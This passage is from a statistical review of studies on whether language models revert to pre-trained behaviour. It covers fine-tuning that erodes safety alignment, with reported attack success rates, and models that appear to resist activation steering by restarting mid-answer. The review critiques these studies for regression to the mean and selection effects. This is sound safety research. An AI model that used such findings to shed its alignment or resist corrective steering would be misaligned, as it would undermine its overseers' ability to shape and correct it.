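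The proof assumes that all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. It also describes a model trained on all the data at once, whereas a fine-tuned model trains on the datasets in sequence and no longer sees the earlier ones.

The theorem doesn't predict the second half of the rebound claim either. Substituting the sizes of the datasets into the limiting formula in the proof gives

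$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{d|D_3|}\approx\frac{C}{|D_1|}$$

where $\gamma_2$ is the normalised compression rate of the alignment data and $C$ is a constant that depends on the assumed distribution. The size of the alignment dataset cancels out. A model aligned on 10,000 examples should therefore lose its alignment about as fast as one aligned on 1,000, so the claim that deeper alignment reverses faster has to rest on the experiments.

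### Is it easier to train backwards?

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and BeaverTails (safety). They split each dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each part. They then trained the checkpoints on one another's answers to new prompts. Training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers continues in the original direction, while training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers goes backwards. Three pairs of checkpoints for each model and dataset gave 27 comparisons. In all 27, the backward direction had the lower training loss, meaning that the model predicted its training text better.

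The differences range from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to 0.0961, with a median of 0.016, and ten are below 0.01. The paper gives one loss per direction and no error bars, so none of the smallest differences is evidence on its own.

Their agreement is much harder to attribute to chance. If the 27 signs were independent coin flips, all of them would favour the backward direction about once in 134 million tries, but the three comparisons for each model and dataset reuse the same three checkpoints. Even if each set of three always agreed, leaving only nine independent coin flips, the chance would be 1 in 512. The nine groups also share base models and datasets, which weakens the evidence further, but noise still looks like a poor explanation.

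A systematic difference between the two directions could produce the same agreement, however, and the design allows at least two. The directions use different target text, and some text is easier to predict. For a model $q$ trained on text from a source $P$, the expected loss is

$$L=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q)$$

The first term of the loss is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and only the second depends on how far the model is from its target. If checkpoint 1 writes more predictable answers than checkpoint 2, training checkpoint 2 on checkpoint 1's answers will have a lower loss than the reverse, even if there is no resistance. Training backwards also always starts from the checkpoint with more fine-tuning, which may be better at predicting answers of this kind.

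The published losses allow a partial check. Checkpoint 2 is the target of one forward run and one backward run, and the starting point of one of each.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Backward loss is lower in |
|---|---|---|
| All published pairs | Neither start nor target | 27 of 27 |
| From 3 to 2, against from 1 to 2 | Target text | 8 of 9 |
| From 2 to 1, against from 2 to 3 | Starting checkpoint | 5 of 9 |

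When both runs train on the same target text, the backward run still usually has the lower loss, so differences in the text can't fully explain its advantage. This assumes that both runs used the same set of collected answers. When both runs start from the same checkpoint, the backward run has the lower loss only about half the time. The four exceptions are the two Llama 2 models on TruthfulQA and BeaverTails. A pull toward earlier behaviour should appear in this comparison too, unless differences in the target text hide it. An advantage for the checkpoint with more training fits the table better, because it would appear only when the starting checkpoints differ.

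Measuring each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would estimate $H(P)$, and subtracting that estimate would remove the difference in predictability. The experiment would still only compare three stages of fine-tuning with one another. No run trains a model toward the pre-trained model's answers, which is where resistance is supposed to pull it.

### Narrowing and crossing

Ji and colleagues' rebound experiment is closer to the usual study of a return to baseline. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable IMDb film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails in the other. A classifier measured the share of favourable continuations in the first task, and a separate model scored safety in the second. Models with more positive training scored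 higher at first, fell faster on a small amount of negative data, and ended up scoring lower than the others. The fall then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast phase to rebound and the slow phase to resistance near the pre-trained distribution.

A fast change followed by a slow one is weak evidence, because ordinary learning often follows the same pattern. As a model gets better at predicting its training examples, each further example changes it less. The reversed order of the models is more interesting, because regression to the mean cannot produce it on average.

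Suppose two models from the same pool first score $y_A$ and $y_B$, with $y_A$ higher. Each is expected to move toward the pool mean by the same proportion, so the expected gap on a second test is

$$E[\text{second gap}]=r\,(y_A-y_B)$$

where $r$ is the reliability. Scores of 90% and 80% with a reliability of 0.6 should end up 6 points apart instead of 10. The gap narrows, and at a reliability of zero it disappears, but its expected sign never changes. If the models come from different pools, with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, the expected gap is $(1-r)(m_A-m_B)+r(y_A-y_B)$. This can be negative only if the higher-scoring model comes from the pool with the lower mean. In this experiment, that would require more positive training to produce lower scores on average, and it did the opposite.

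Selection has little role here because Ji and colleagues fixed the amounts of data in advance instead of following up the highest scores. Noise could still reverse the order of the models' scores in a single experiment. If negative training brought all four models to the same underlying rate, their final measured order would be random. The model with the most positive training would come last one time in four, and the whole order would reverse one time in 24.

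Ji and colleagues report the pattern for both tasks and both models, which makes it less likely that the order is due to chance. But the points on each curve come from the same starting model. If one fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples happened to produce a fragile model, that single run could explain low scores at all five amounts of negative data. Ji and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used. In the Greek study, changing only the seed moved one model's accuracy by more than 7 points, so a crossing would be convincing only if it recurred when the first round of training was repeated.

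The paper's later graphs compare Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and TinyLlama checkpoints pre-trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Each line combines the results for different amounts of positive data, and the shaded band is the standard deviation across those amounts, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pre-training. Three models would line up in the predicted order one time in six by chance, though the pattern recurred on both tasks and, for pre-training, with earlier checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens. Larger models may also learn more from each negative example.

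Ji and colleagues also found elasticity on the film reviews when they reversed the order of the positive and negative data, when they used a 72-billion-parameter model, and when the second round used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. These variations make it less likely that the fall itself was an accident of one setup, but they don't show how often the final order would reverse if the same setup were repeated.

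A crossing that held across seeds would show that the first round of training had a lasting effect that the score doesn't measure. If a model's next score depended only on its current score and the training data, two models that reached the same score would have the same expected path from then on, and neither would consistently overtake the other.

That trace could be knowledge of how film reviews are written rather than a stored pre-trained disposition. A model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews has already learned the style and vocabulary, so when unfavourable reviews follow, it only has to change the verdict. A model trained on 1,000 still has to learn both. The model with more positive training could then become negative faster and overtake the other without any pull toward pre-training. Training first on neutral reviews would separate the two explanations, but reversing the order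 of the favourable and unfavourable sets would not, because unfavourable reviews teach the same style.

### A return repeated over three seeds

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* comes closest to a replication. It uses Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with three seeds that change the order and selection of the training examples. Besides film reviews and safety, it covers emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The quick return to baseline mentioned earlier appeared in every setting. The return was large and repeated across seeds, so neither sampling noise nor a lucky training run explains it. But the paper describes no crossing, so the most distinctive part of the rebound claim still lacks a clear replication.

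Training a safe model on unsafe answers should make it less safe even if it has no tendency to return to its original behavior. The researchers therefore also trained some safe models on Alpaca, which isn't designed to make models more or less safe. Safety still declined. Among models with the same safety rate, it declined faster in those that had learned one fixed refusal sentence than in those that had learned safe answers in ten styles. This suggests that what a model learned in the first round affects how easily further training removes it, though ordinary helpful answers might also displace a single refusal sentence directly.

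The rebound force in the paper's theory is a restoring process that needs no memory of the baseline. In the simplest case, where training on one token doesn't affect the predictions for others, it is

$$F_{\text{rebound}}=-p\sum_i a_i^2+(1-p)\sum_i b_i^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an aligned answer, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities that the next token is $i$ given that the answer will or will not be aligned, respectively. The force lowers $p$ when it is near 1 and raises it when it is near 0, and its formula has no term for the pre-trained model. A narrow set of aligned answers concentrates the $a_i$ on a few tokens, which makes the downward force stronger.

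The rebound and driving forces are also the two parts of the difference between the training data and the model's predictions, and they cancel when the predictions match the data. Further training therefore pulls the model toward the new data. Its score may pass through the baseline on the way, but the theory does not imply that it will stop there.

The paper then tests whether a model whose score has returned to baseline is the same as before. Checkpoints from the reverse training whose scores matched the baseline were trained on the original behaviour again. Models that had a longer first round of training relearned it faster. The paper calls this rehearsal priming and attributes it to a residue of the first round that the score doesn't show.

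The matching is less exact than the scores suggest. For safety and film reviews, the chosen checkpoint had to score within 0.5 points of the baseline, but a rate between 50% and 80% measured on 1,000 responses has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 points. The misalignment test had only 44 prompts, so a single answer moves the score by 2.3 points. The researchers searched neighbouring checkpoints for the closest score, which tends to select those that sampling error happened to place at the baseline. The true rates of some were probably still a few points away, and any that remained closer to the original behaviour needed less change to return to it.

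The probabilities of the first-round answers are stronger evidence of a residue. At the matched checkpoints, Gemma-2-2B gave each token of the safe BeaverTails answers more probability, on a geometric average, than it had before any safety training. The increase was about 26% when the first round lasted 128 steps and 40% when it lasted 1,024. These are rises of 0.23 and 0.34 in log probability, and the three seeds never differed by more than 0.03 at the same length of training. For the film reviews, the probabilities also rose with every increase in the length of the first round, in all three seeds. For misalignment, they stayed above the original level but rose less regularly.

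So the score had returned to baseline, but the model still kept a trace of the fine-tuning. This is almost the reverse of the usual inference from a returning score, that the *original* disposition survived. It doesn't contradict elasticity, since a model can move back toward its original state without fully returning to it. The trace may also have little to do with safety. Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the safe answers used in the first round, and Gemma may have kept some of their phrasing while losing their caution.

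### Moving toward the pre-trained model

A stronger case for elasticity would show that further training moves a model toward its pre-trained version, not just that it undoes the alignment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured how far models were from both their pre-trained and aligned versions. They fine-tuned aligned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly. In separate runs, they used the examples with the largest gradients (those that would change the model's weights most), examples with gradients near the median, and random examples.

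The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each fine-tuned model and the two earlier versions, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Examples | Distance to pre-trained | Distance to aligned | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
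| LLaMA | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| LLaMA | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| LLaMA | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Training on examples with large gradients left both models further from the aligned version and closer to the pre-trained one. Bach and colleagues call this consistent with elastic reversion. The order is the same in both models, but each entry is a single value with no measure of spread across training runs, and some of the differences for Qwen are only 0.01 or 0.02.

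The training examples may also move aligned models toward their pre-trained behaviour. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, where the aligned models' long answers differed from the brief ones in the data. If the pre-trained models also tended to answer briefly, learning to be brief would bring an aligned model closer to its pre-trained version even if it had retained none of its earlier behaviour. A control would use examples with equally large gradients whose answers differ from those of both versions. If the model still moved toward its pre-trained version, the training data couldn't be the reason.

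Bach and colleagues compared the direction of the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pre-trained ones. In some parts of the final layer, examples with large gradients pointed slightly more toward the pre-trained weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.119 against 0.104 in one part of Qwen. There was no difference in the middle layers. They describe this result as preliminary, and their method of choosing examples doesn't depend on it.

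### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Separating the influence of pre-training from that of the fine-tuning data requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both models' usual instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds for each of the four combinations.

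Before comparing the combinations, the researchers measured how much the seed alone changed the bias scores, which ranged from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no systematic bias. Across three seeds, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averaging the three seeds gave a more stable pattern. Across the biases, these averages correlated with the original fine-tuned model's scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

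Itzhak and colleagues then asked whether models resembled each other more when they shared pre-training or when they shared instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each model is much closer to its own group than to the other. Grouping by pre-trained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Models were therefore more alike when they shared pre-training, although a score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlapped heavily. When they used scores for individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, the score was 0.066 for pre-trained model and 0.034 for instruction data.

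Repeated seeds do not increase the number of pre-trained models. Four combinations can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so grouping by pre-training would fit best one time in three even if neither factor mattered. Itzhak and colleagues found the same result in six publicly available models based on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. If the two sets are independent, the probability of getting both results by chance is about one in nine.

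One of the biases Itzhak and colleagues studied was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They chose one form of it partly because the original models differed so much, with OLMo scoring −0.32 and T5 0.50. When they trained the same pre-trained models again, each on its usual data, the averages were −0.20 and 0.10, so the gap shrank from 0.82 to 0.30. Regression to the mean should shrink a gap they picked for its size. They also trained small added matrices instead of all the weights and used a smaller version of Flan, which may have contributed. Yet all six OLMo runs stayed below zero and all six T5 runs stayed above it, including those trained on the other model's data.

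This is better evidence of a lasting influence from the pre-trained model than a single reversal would be, because it held across new seeds and new data. That influence includes more than the pre-training text, since OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Before fine-tuning, the two models scored only 0.04 and −0.03 on the same measure, so the difference appeared only after fine-tuning and was not a visible bias that fine-tuning had hidden. Itzhak and colleagues attribute it to a latent bias, meaning a tendency from pre-training that becomes visible through fine-tuning. They never shifted a bias and then tested whether it returned, so their results can't show whether a latent bias would bring it back.

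Few studies repeat the training, because it costs far more than testing a finished model. For this reason, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which studies alignment training placed before the final fine-tuning, takes most of its results from a single trained model. For one version of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it repeated the final fine-tuning to produce five sets of models. Repeating only the last stage doesn't measure chance variation from the earlier stages. In a study of rebound, the equivalent would be to repeat the negative training from one positively trained model. This could not show whether that model was unusually fragile to begin with.

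## Steered models that recover in the middle of a response

A model can also seem to return to its usual behaviour within a single response, while it is still being steered. McKenzie and colleagues call this Endogenous Steering Resistance. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the usual behaviour is still stored in them, but that doesn't explain why an answer would improve while the steering continues.

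The researchers steered the models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable topic. They asked the models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. For each response, they picked a random feature unrelated to the question and added its direction to the model's activity at every token. They excluded features that were already active in normal answers to the question and those with very abstract labels. For each feature, they adjusted the steering strength, aiming for an average score of 30 on the first attempt.

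The judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, looked for explicit restarts such as "Wait, that's not right", split the response at those points and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, or about 361. In 3.8% of all responses, or about 185, it restarted and a later attempt scored higher than the first. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, but the researchers chose the 70B model's steering layer partly because recoveries were clearer there, which may have inflated its rate.

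### Half of the restarts improve

About 51% of the 361 restarts led to a higher score. If the attempts were interchangeable, the last would score higher than the first half the time, or a little less often if some pairs tied. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so 51% is consistent with chance.

The evidence for recovery is weaker if restarts mostly follow bad attempts. First-attempt scores were bimodal, with most responses either staying roughly on topic or going completely off it. Suppose a quarter of all attempts score 90 and the rest score about 5, for an average close to the 26.3 that Llama-3.3-70B scored on first attempts. Suppose also that the model restarts only after a failure, and that the second attempt is another draw from the same distribution. The second attempt will succeed 25% of the time. In the other 75% it will fail again, but will still score slightly higher than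 the first about half the time. Up to 62% of restarts would then count as improvements, and the average score would rise by 21 points, even if the model had no ability to correct itself.

A second attempt isn't really a fresh draw, because the off-topic text is still in the context and may drag the new attempt off topic too. Against that handicap, an improvement rate of 51% could reflect some real correction. But the rate alone can't establish it, and it barely changes from one condition to another:

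| Llama-3.3-70B | Restarted | Improved | Share of restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Steered, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
| Steered, 26 chosen features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Steered, 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Steered, 20 new questions | 9.6% | 5.0% | 52% |
| Steered with directions from Wikipedia articles | 5.4% | 3.6% | 67% |

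The last row comes from only 15 restarts. In the other rows, the restart rate varies almost sixfold, while the share of restarts that improved stays near one half. The improvement rate, which McKenzie and colleagues use as their main measure, is therefore close to half the restart rate, and a control that changes it does so mostly by changing how often the model restarts.

McKenzie and colleagues got the same result from training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples in which an answer wanders off topic, admits it and starts again. They excluded the off-topic part from the training signal so that the model would learn the correction but not the mistake. The model restarted more often when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved stayed flat. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that the model may learn the surface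 behaviour without the monitoring behind it. Another possibility is that a second attempt under steering is largely a new random sample, so more restarts would produce more improvements at the same rate. Their project page is inconsistent about the fine-tuned model, describing it in one place as no better at succeeding and in another as having learned how to succeed.

They also varied the steering strength over ten levels. Restarts improved most often, 83% of the time, at a strength one standard deviation below the calibrated one. A correction mechanism that works best against moderate steering could explain this peak, but so could chance, because weaker steering raises the average score of all attempts and makes a failed attempt more likely to be followed by a better one.

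The counts behind that peak must be small. The paper reports about 226 responses per level, with successful corrections peaking at 1.0% of responses, or about two. An improvement rate of 83% requires at least five successes out of six restarts, and five successes would be 2.2% of 226 responses. That is inconsistent with the reported 1.0%, so the location of the peak is unreliable.

### What sets off a restart

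None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. By the rule of three, the upper limit for the true rate is about 0.04%. Even if Llama-3.3-70B wrote only a fifth of those responses, its limit would be about 0.2%, far below 7.4%. This rules out both a habit of restarting on these questions and a judge that finds restarts in ordinary text.

A steered model that restarts its answer may be reacting to the change in its internal activity or to the irrelevant text that steering has produced. To separate the two, the researchers took the opening of a steered, off-topic response, placed it in the context of an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B as though the model had already written it, and let the model continue.

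| Length of the off-topic opening | Responses | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% |
| 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
| 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |

The off-topic text alone is enough to make the model restart. The model wrote these continuations without steering, and it restarted about as often as it did under steering, or more often. Whatever produces the restarts therefore doesn't need to detect tampering with internal activity. It could respond to the visible mismatch between a question about fractions and a paragraph about aqueducts.

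About 95% of these restarts improved, compared with about 50% in a steered run on the same source questions. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of recovery than it sounds, because the off-topic opening scores very little and an unsteered model scores around 90 on these questions under almost any conditions, so nearly any new attempt it makes would be an improvement. The gap between 95% and 50% mostly measures how much steering damages a second attempt.

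Steered responses also restarted less often, in only 2 to 3% of cases, but this is not clear evidence that steering suppresses restarts. To obtain long off-topic openings, the researchers had to use questions on which the model had not corrected itself early, and this selection lowers the steered rate. They also didn't keep the steered counts for each length, so the uncertainty is unknown. Three of the four unsteered rates are higher than the main experiment's 7.4%, and one is about the same. The four groups probably share many openings, so they are weaker evidence than 678 independent responses would be.

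### Removing features

The paper's most ambitious claim is that particular features inside the model contribute to the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues took one normal response to each of the 38 questions, shuffled the responses so that every question had the wrong one, and searched for features whose activity differed between the correct and the shuffled pairs. They found 26. When they set all 26 to zero during steering, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful ones from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same, 27.4 against 26.3, so removing the features didn't simply make the model better or worse at answering.

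With about 4,875 responses in each group, the drop in successful restarts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.038\times0.962}{4877}+\frac{0.028\times0.972}{4875}}\approx 0.0036$$

so a difference of 1.0 point is about 2.8 standard errors. The drop in all restarts is about 3.8. Both would be convincing if every response were independent, but the responses answer only 38 questions, about 128 each. Question noise mostly cancels in the subtraction, but not if the ablation works on some questions and not on others. A correlation of $\rho$ among responses to the same question multiplies the variance by $1+127\rho$. If the correlation left after the subtraction were only 0.01, the 2.8 standard errors would shrink to 1.8, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. An analysis that resampled whole questions would settle this.

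Removing any 26 active features might disrupt restarts. To test this, the researchers removed three random sets, matched to the chosen features for how often and how strongly they were active. Across 14,450 responses, successful restarts rose slightly, to 4.2%. This is a good control because only the choice of features differs, and the gap between 4.2% and the chosen set's 2.8% is too large to be sampling error. But with only three random sets for comparison, if sets of features naturally differ in their effects on restarts, any given set would have the lowest rate of the four one time in four. Testing twenty random sets would show how unusual the chosen one is.

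The same 38 questions served to find the features and to test them, so the researchers repeated the experiment on 20 new questions about biology, history, economics, physics and literature. Without ablation, 5.0% of responses restarted and improved, or 12 out of 239. That is good evidence that the behaviour isn't peculiar to the first set of questions. The ablation results are much weaker:

| New questions | Responses | Restarted | Improved |
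|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 239 | 23 | 12 |
| 18 features more active in mismatched pairs removed | 239 | 13 | 8 |
| 8 features more active in matched pairs removed | 240 | 11 | 7 |
| All 26 removed | 238 | 14 | 9 |

The paper's text describes reductions of 30 to 45%, but removing all 26 features lowered the rate of successful restarts by only about a quarter, from 5.0% to 3.8%. Based on counts reconstructed from the published percentages, that is a difference of three responses, or about 0.7 standard errors. All three ablations are also compared with the same noisy baseline.

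McKenzie and colleagues had not expected the eight features that respond more to on-topic text to matter, and they suggest that these features may play an inhibitory role in a more complicated circuit. But the three groups had 7, 8 and 9 successes, and differences this small don't yet need a circuit to explain them.

They also recorded the features' activity in 146 successful corrections. It was 4.4 times as high in the off-topic part as in 50 responses that answered properly the first time, and it began to fall before the restart. The ratio is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had picked the features for differing between on-topic and off-topic text, and more of them respond to off-topic text. It would be more useful to compare the corrections with steered responses that went just as far off topic and never restarted. If the features were equally active in those, their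 activity would reflect the off-topic text without predicting a correction.

A final variation replaced the autoencoder's directions with ones taken from 62 random Wikipedia article titles. Ten of 278 responses (3.6%, 95% interval 2.0 to 6.5%) restarted and improved. Restarts therefore don't depend on one way of building a steering vector, though the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the original 3.8%.

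### How good is the text after a restart?

Comparing the quality of the model's answer after a restart with what it would have written anyway is a better test than counting improvements. The matched-prefix experiment attempts this with 447 episodes. A restart might help only because it puts a few on-topic words into the context, which make further on-topic words more likely. To test this, the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic opening of matched length and scored its continuation.

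| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered, no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered, on-topic opening supplied | 30.4 |
| Steered, text after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The supplied opening raised the score by 22 points, and the model's own restart raised it by 46. If the comparison were fair, this would be the paper's strongest evidence that more than luck is involved.

Comparing the average score of 54.5 for restarts with the 30.4 for continuations isn't fair, because the paper counts a restart as an episode of steering resistance only if the second attempt improved on the first. The 54.5 is the average score of those second attempts, so it excludes failed restarts. The 30.4 includes failed continuations, because continuations didn't have to improve to be counted.

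The size of the distortion can be estimated roughly. In the main experiment, 51% of restarts improved. The other 49% scored no higher than their own first attempts, by definition. If those first attempts were as poor as the steered responses in this experiment, the average over all restarts would be at most

$$0.51\times54.5+0.49\times8.7\approx 32$$

which is hardly above the 30.4 for a supplied opening. If they were as good as the average first attempt in the main experiment, 26.3, the limit would be about 41. An apparent advantage of 24 points would shrink to somewhere between 2 and 10, or less.

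This calculation has to mix different runs, because the 447 episodes can't all have come from the main experiment, which produced only about 361 restarts, of which about 185 improved. The episodes may also be harder than usual, since 8.7 is far below 26.3. If the 8.7 comes from fresh responses to the same questions with the same steering, even a score of 30 after a restart would be a real improvement. If it comes from the failed first attempts themselves, selection has lowered it, just as it raised the 54.5. Scoring the text after every restart, successful or not, would remove most of the doubt.

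### Recoveries that had not happened

All of these results depend on a judge that knows which topic the steering favours and can read both attempts at once. The phrase "I made a mistake" therefore signals to the judge which attempt should be better. McKenzie and colleagues had four other models regrade 1,000 responses, including every one with a restart. Pairs of judges agreed 90 to 96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt. When both found several, they agreed just as often on whether the score had improved. All five judges, including the original, ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. The result therefore doesn't depend on a bias peculiar to one judge, but all five could share a bias toward text that announces a correction. Scoring the attempts separately, in random order and without the restart phrase, would test for this.

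The researchers also wanted to catch silent recoveries, in which a response drifts back to the question without an explicit correction, so they wrote a second set of instructions for what they call a holistic judge. They told the judge that steering was pushing the model off topic, asked whether the response seemed to "find its footing", and requested a score from 0 to 10. A person then rated 40 of the same responses without seeing the judge's scores.

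The person gave an average score of 3.3 to responses that the judge scored 8 or higher for recovery. Some of these responses had never gone off topic, and the judge had mistaken a coherent answer for a recovered one. Others had not recovered, because they were entirely in a language other than English or had the same mild contamination throughout.

Part of the gap is regression to the mean. The sample covered different ranges of the judge's scores, and the responses the judge scored lowest averaged 0.3 from the judge and 1.4 from the human rater. The judge's individual errors are better evidence that it was biased, because they are visible in the responses.

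The researchers rightly dropped the holistic judge from all their quantitative claims. They still note that it reproduced the main patterns, such as more recovery in larger models of the same family, and take this as a sign that explicit restarts are part of a broader phenomenon. That inference is weak because, if larger models write more coherent answers under steering, a judge that scores coherence as recovery would find the same pattern in models that never recover.

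### How unevenly steering works

A second attempt can also improve without luck or self-correction. The same steering vector can have very different effects on different text, so it may have less effect on what the model writes next.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this variation in Llama-2-7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They built each vector by taking the model's average activity on answers that showed a behaviour and subtracting its average activity on answers that didn't. For every test question, they compared the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour with and without steering. Steering increased this preference on average but decreased it on about a third of the questions, and that share ranged from 3% in the most reliable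 set to 50% in the least reliable.

Sampling noise can't explain these reversals, because the researchers read the preference directly from the logits of the two answers instead of sampling text. The vector does push the preference the wrong way on some questions. Longer responses may have a similar problem, since every sentence changes the context on which the vector acts. If a "body positions" vector strongly affects the first paragraph of an answer about probability but only weakly affects the second, the score will rise in the second paragraph. That rise would be a real change in the underlying rate, but it wouldn't require a process that detects and corrects errors.

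Braun and colleagues also found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between random samples, while those built from 200 to 500 examples were almost identical. A researcher who rebuilds a vector from a few examples before the follow-up test may therefore find a weaker effect and mistake it for resistance to steering. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

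The strength of steering matters as much as its direction. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, producing about 1.4 million responses. They counted an attempt as successful if the response showed the concept and answered the prompt. Across all the strengths they tried, only 11 to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. Weak steering usually had no effect and strong steering produced nonsense. The range of strengths that worked was wide for some concepts and very narrow for others, and it varied less between prompts.

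McKenzie and colleagues calibrated one steering strength per feature across all their questions. An average score of 30 can therefore combine questions where the steering was overwhelming with others where it hardly mattered, which would help explain the bimodal scores. Restarts on questions where it hardly mattered would look like successful resistance, even though the steering was never very strong there.

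Fan and colleagues also removed every combination of prompt and concept for which the unsteered response already showed the concept. If responses vary between samples, a single response can't identify all of these combinations. A concept that appears in 20% of unsteered responses would pass the filter 80% of the time, and its later appearances would count as successes for steering.

Other steering methods also give uneven results across models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models, while the original studies had used only a handful. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse, so the models in the original studies may have been lucky choices.

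Much of this variation is predictable, however, which limits how far regression to the mean can go. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to tell in advance whether a vector will work. They compared the distance between the model's average activity on the two kinds of answer with the spread within each kind:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

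Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and the two terms in the denominator are the total variances of the activity on answers with and without the behaviour. Across 38 datasets and many layers, the correlation between this ratio and the measured effect of steering ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 among the six models tested. The researchers calculated the ratio on one half of each dataset and the effect on the other half, so chance errors in the two should be nearly independent.

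A score's correlation with any measure that doesn't share its errors can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so these correlations imply a reliability of at least 0.48 to 0.67 for the measured effects. In a pool like this one, a vector with an unusually large effect should keep at least about half to two-thirds of its lead over the pool's average on a second test. These figures apply to logits on multiple-choice questions, averaged over half a dataset. Scores from a few sampled responses, graded by a judge, will usually be less reliable.

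A steered model can also return to its original behaviour over a period much longer than a single response, even though the steering remains in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested steering that was made a permanent edit to the weights, in five models with up to 14 billion parameters. The edit remained after further fine-tuning, even in runs where the behaviour reverted. The models therefore recovered in some way other than by removing the edit, and the experiments did not show how.

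## Study designs that separate a real return from an artefact

Many of the doubts about recovery in steered models arose because the researchers averaged only the restarts that had improved, or tested an effect on the same questions they had used to find it. They could have avoided both problems by planning the measurements differently. A good design leaves less to correct afterwards, and correcting scores is riskier. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) argues that common corrections are fundamentally flawed when the aim is to estimate how change depends on the starting value. Barnett and colleagues discuss remedies for both the design and the analysis of a study.

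The sixteen steering vectors from earlier, whose underlying rates average 30%, can illustrate each design. The vector that scores highest on a test of 100 responses has an expected score of 39.7% on that test and 32.9% on the next.

### A fresh test of the chosen case

The simplest remedy is to pick the vector with the highest score, set that score aside and test the vector again before changing anything else. The second score, 32.9% on average, becomes the perturbed score to compare with the follow-up. The luck that put the vector in first place doesn't carry over to the new test, so selection causes no further fall on average. In *Regression Toward the Mean and the Study of Change*, Nesselroade, Stigler and Baltes (1980) advise developmental psychologists who study groups with extreme scores to do the same, choosing the group on the first occasion and measuring its change from the second.

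The second test must not share the first test's errors. At temperature zero, repeating the same questions mostly reproduces the same answers, including the lucky ones, so the second test needs new questions. The follow-up should use those new questions too. If the second test reuses the selection questions and the follow-up doesn't, any advantage the vector had on the selection questions will disappear at the follow-up and look like a return to baseline.

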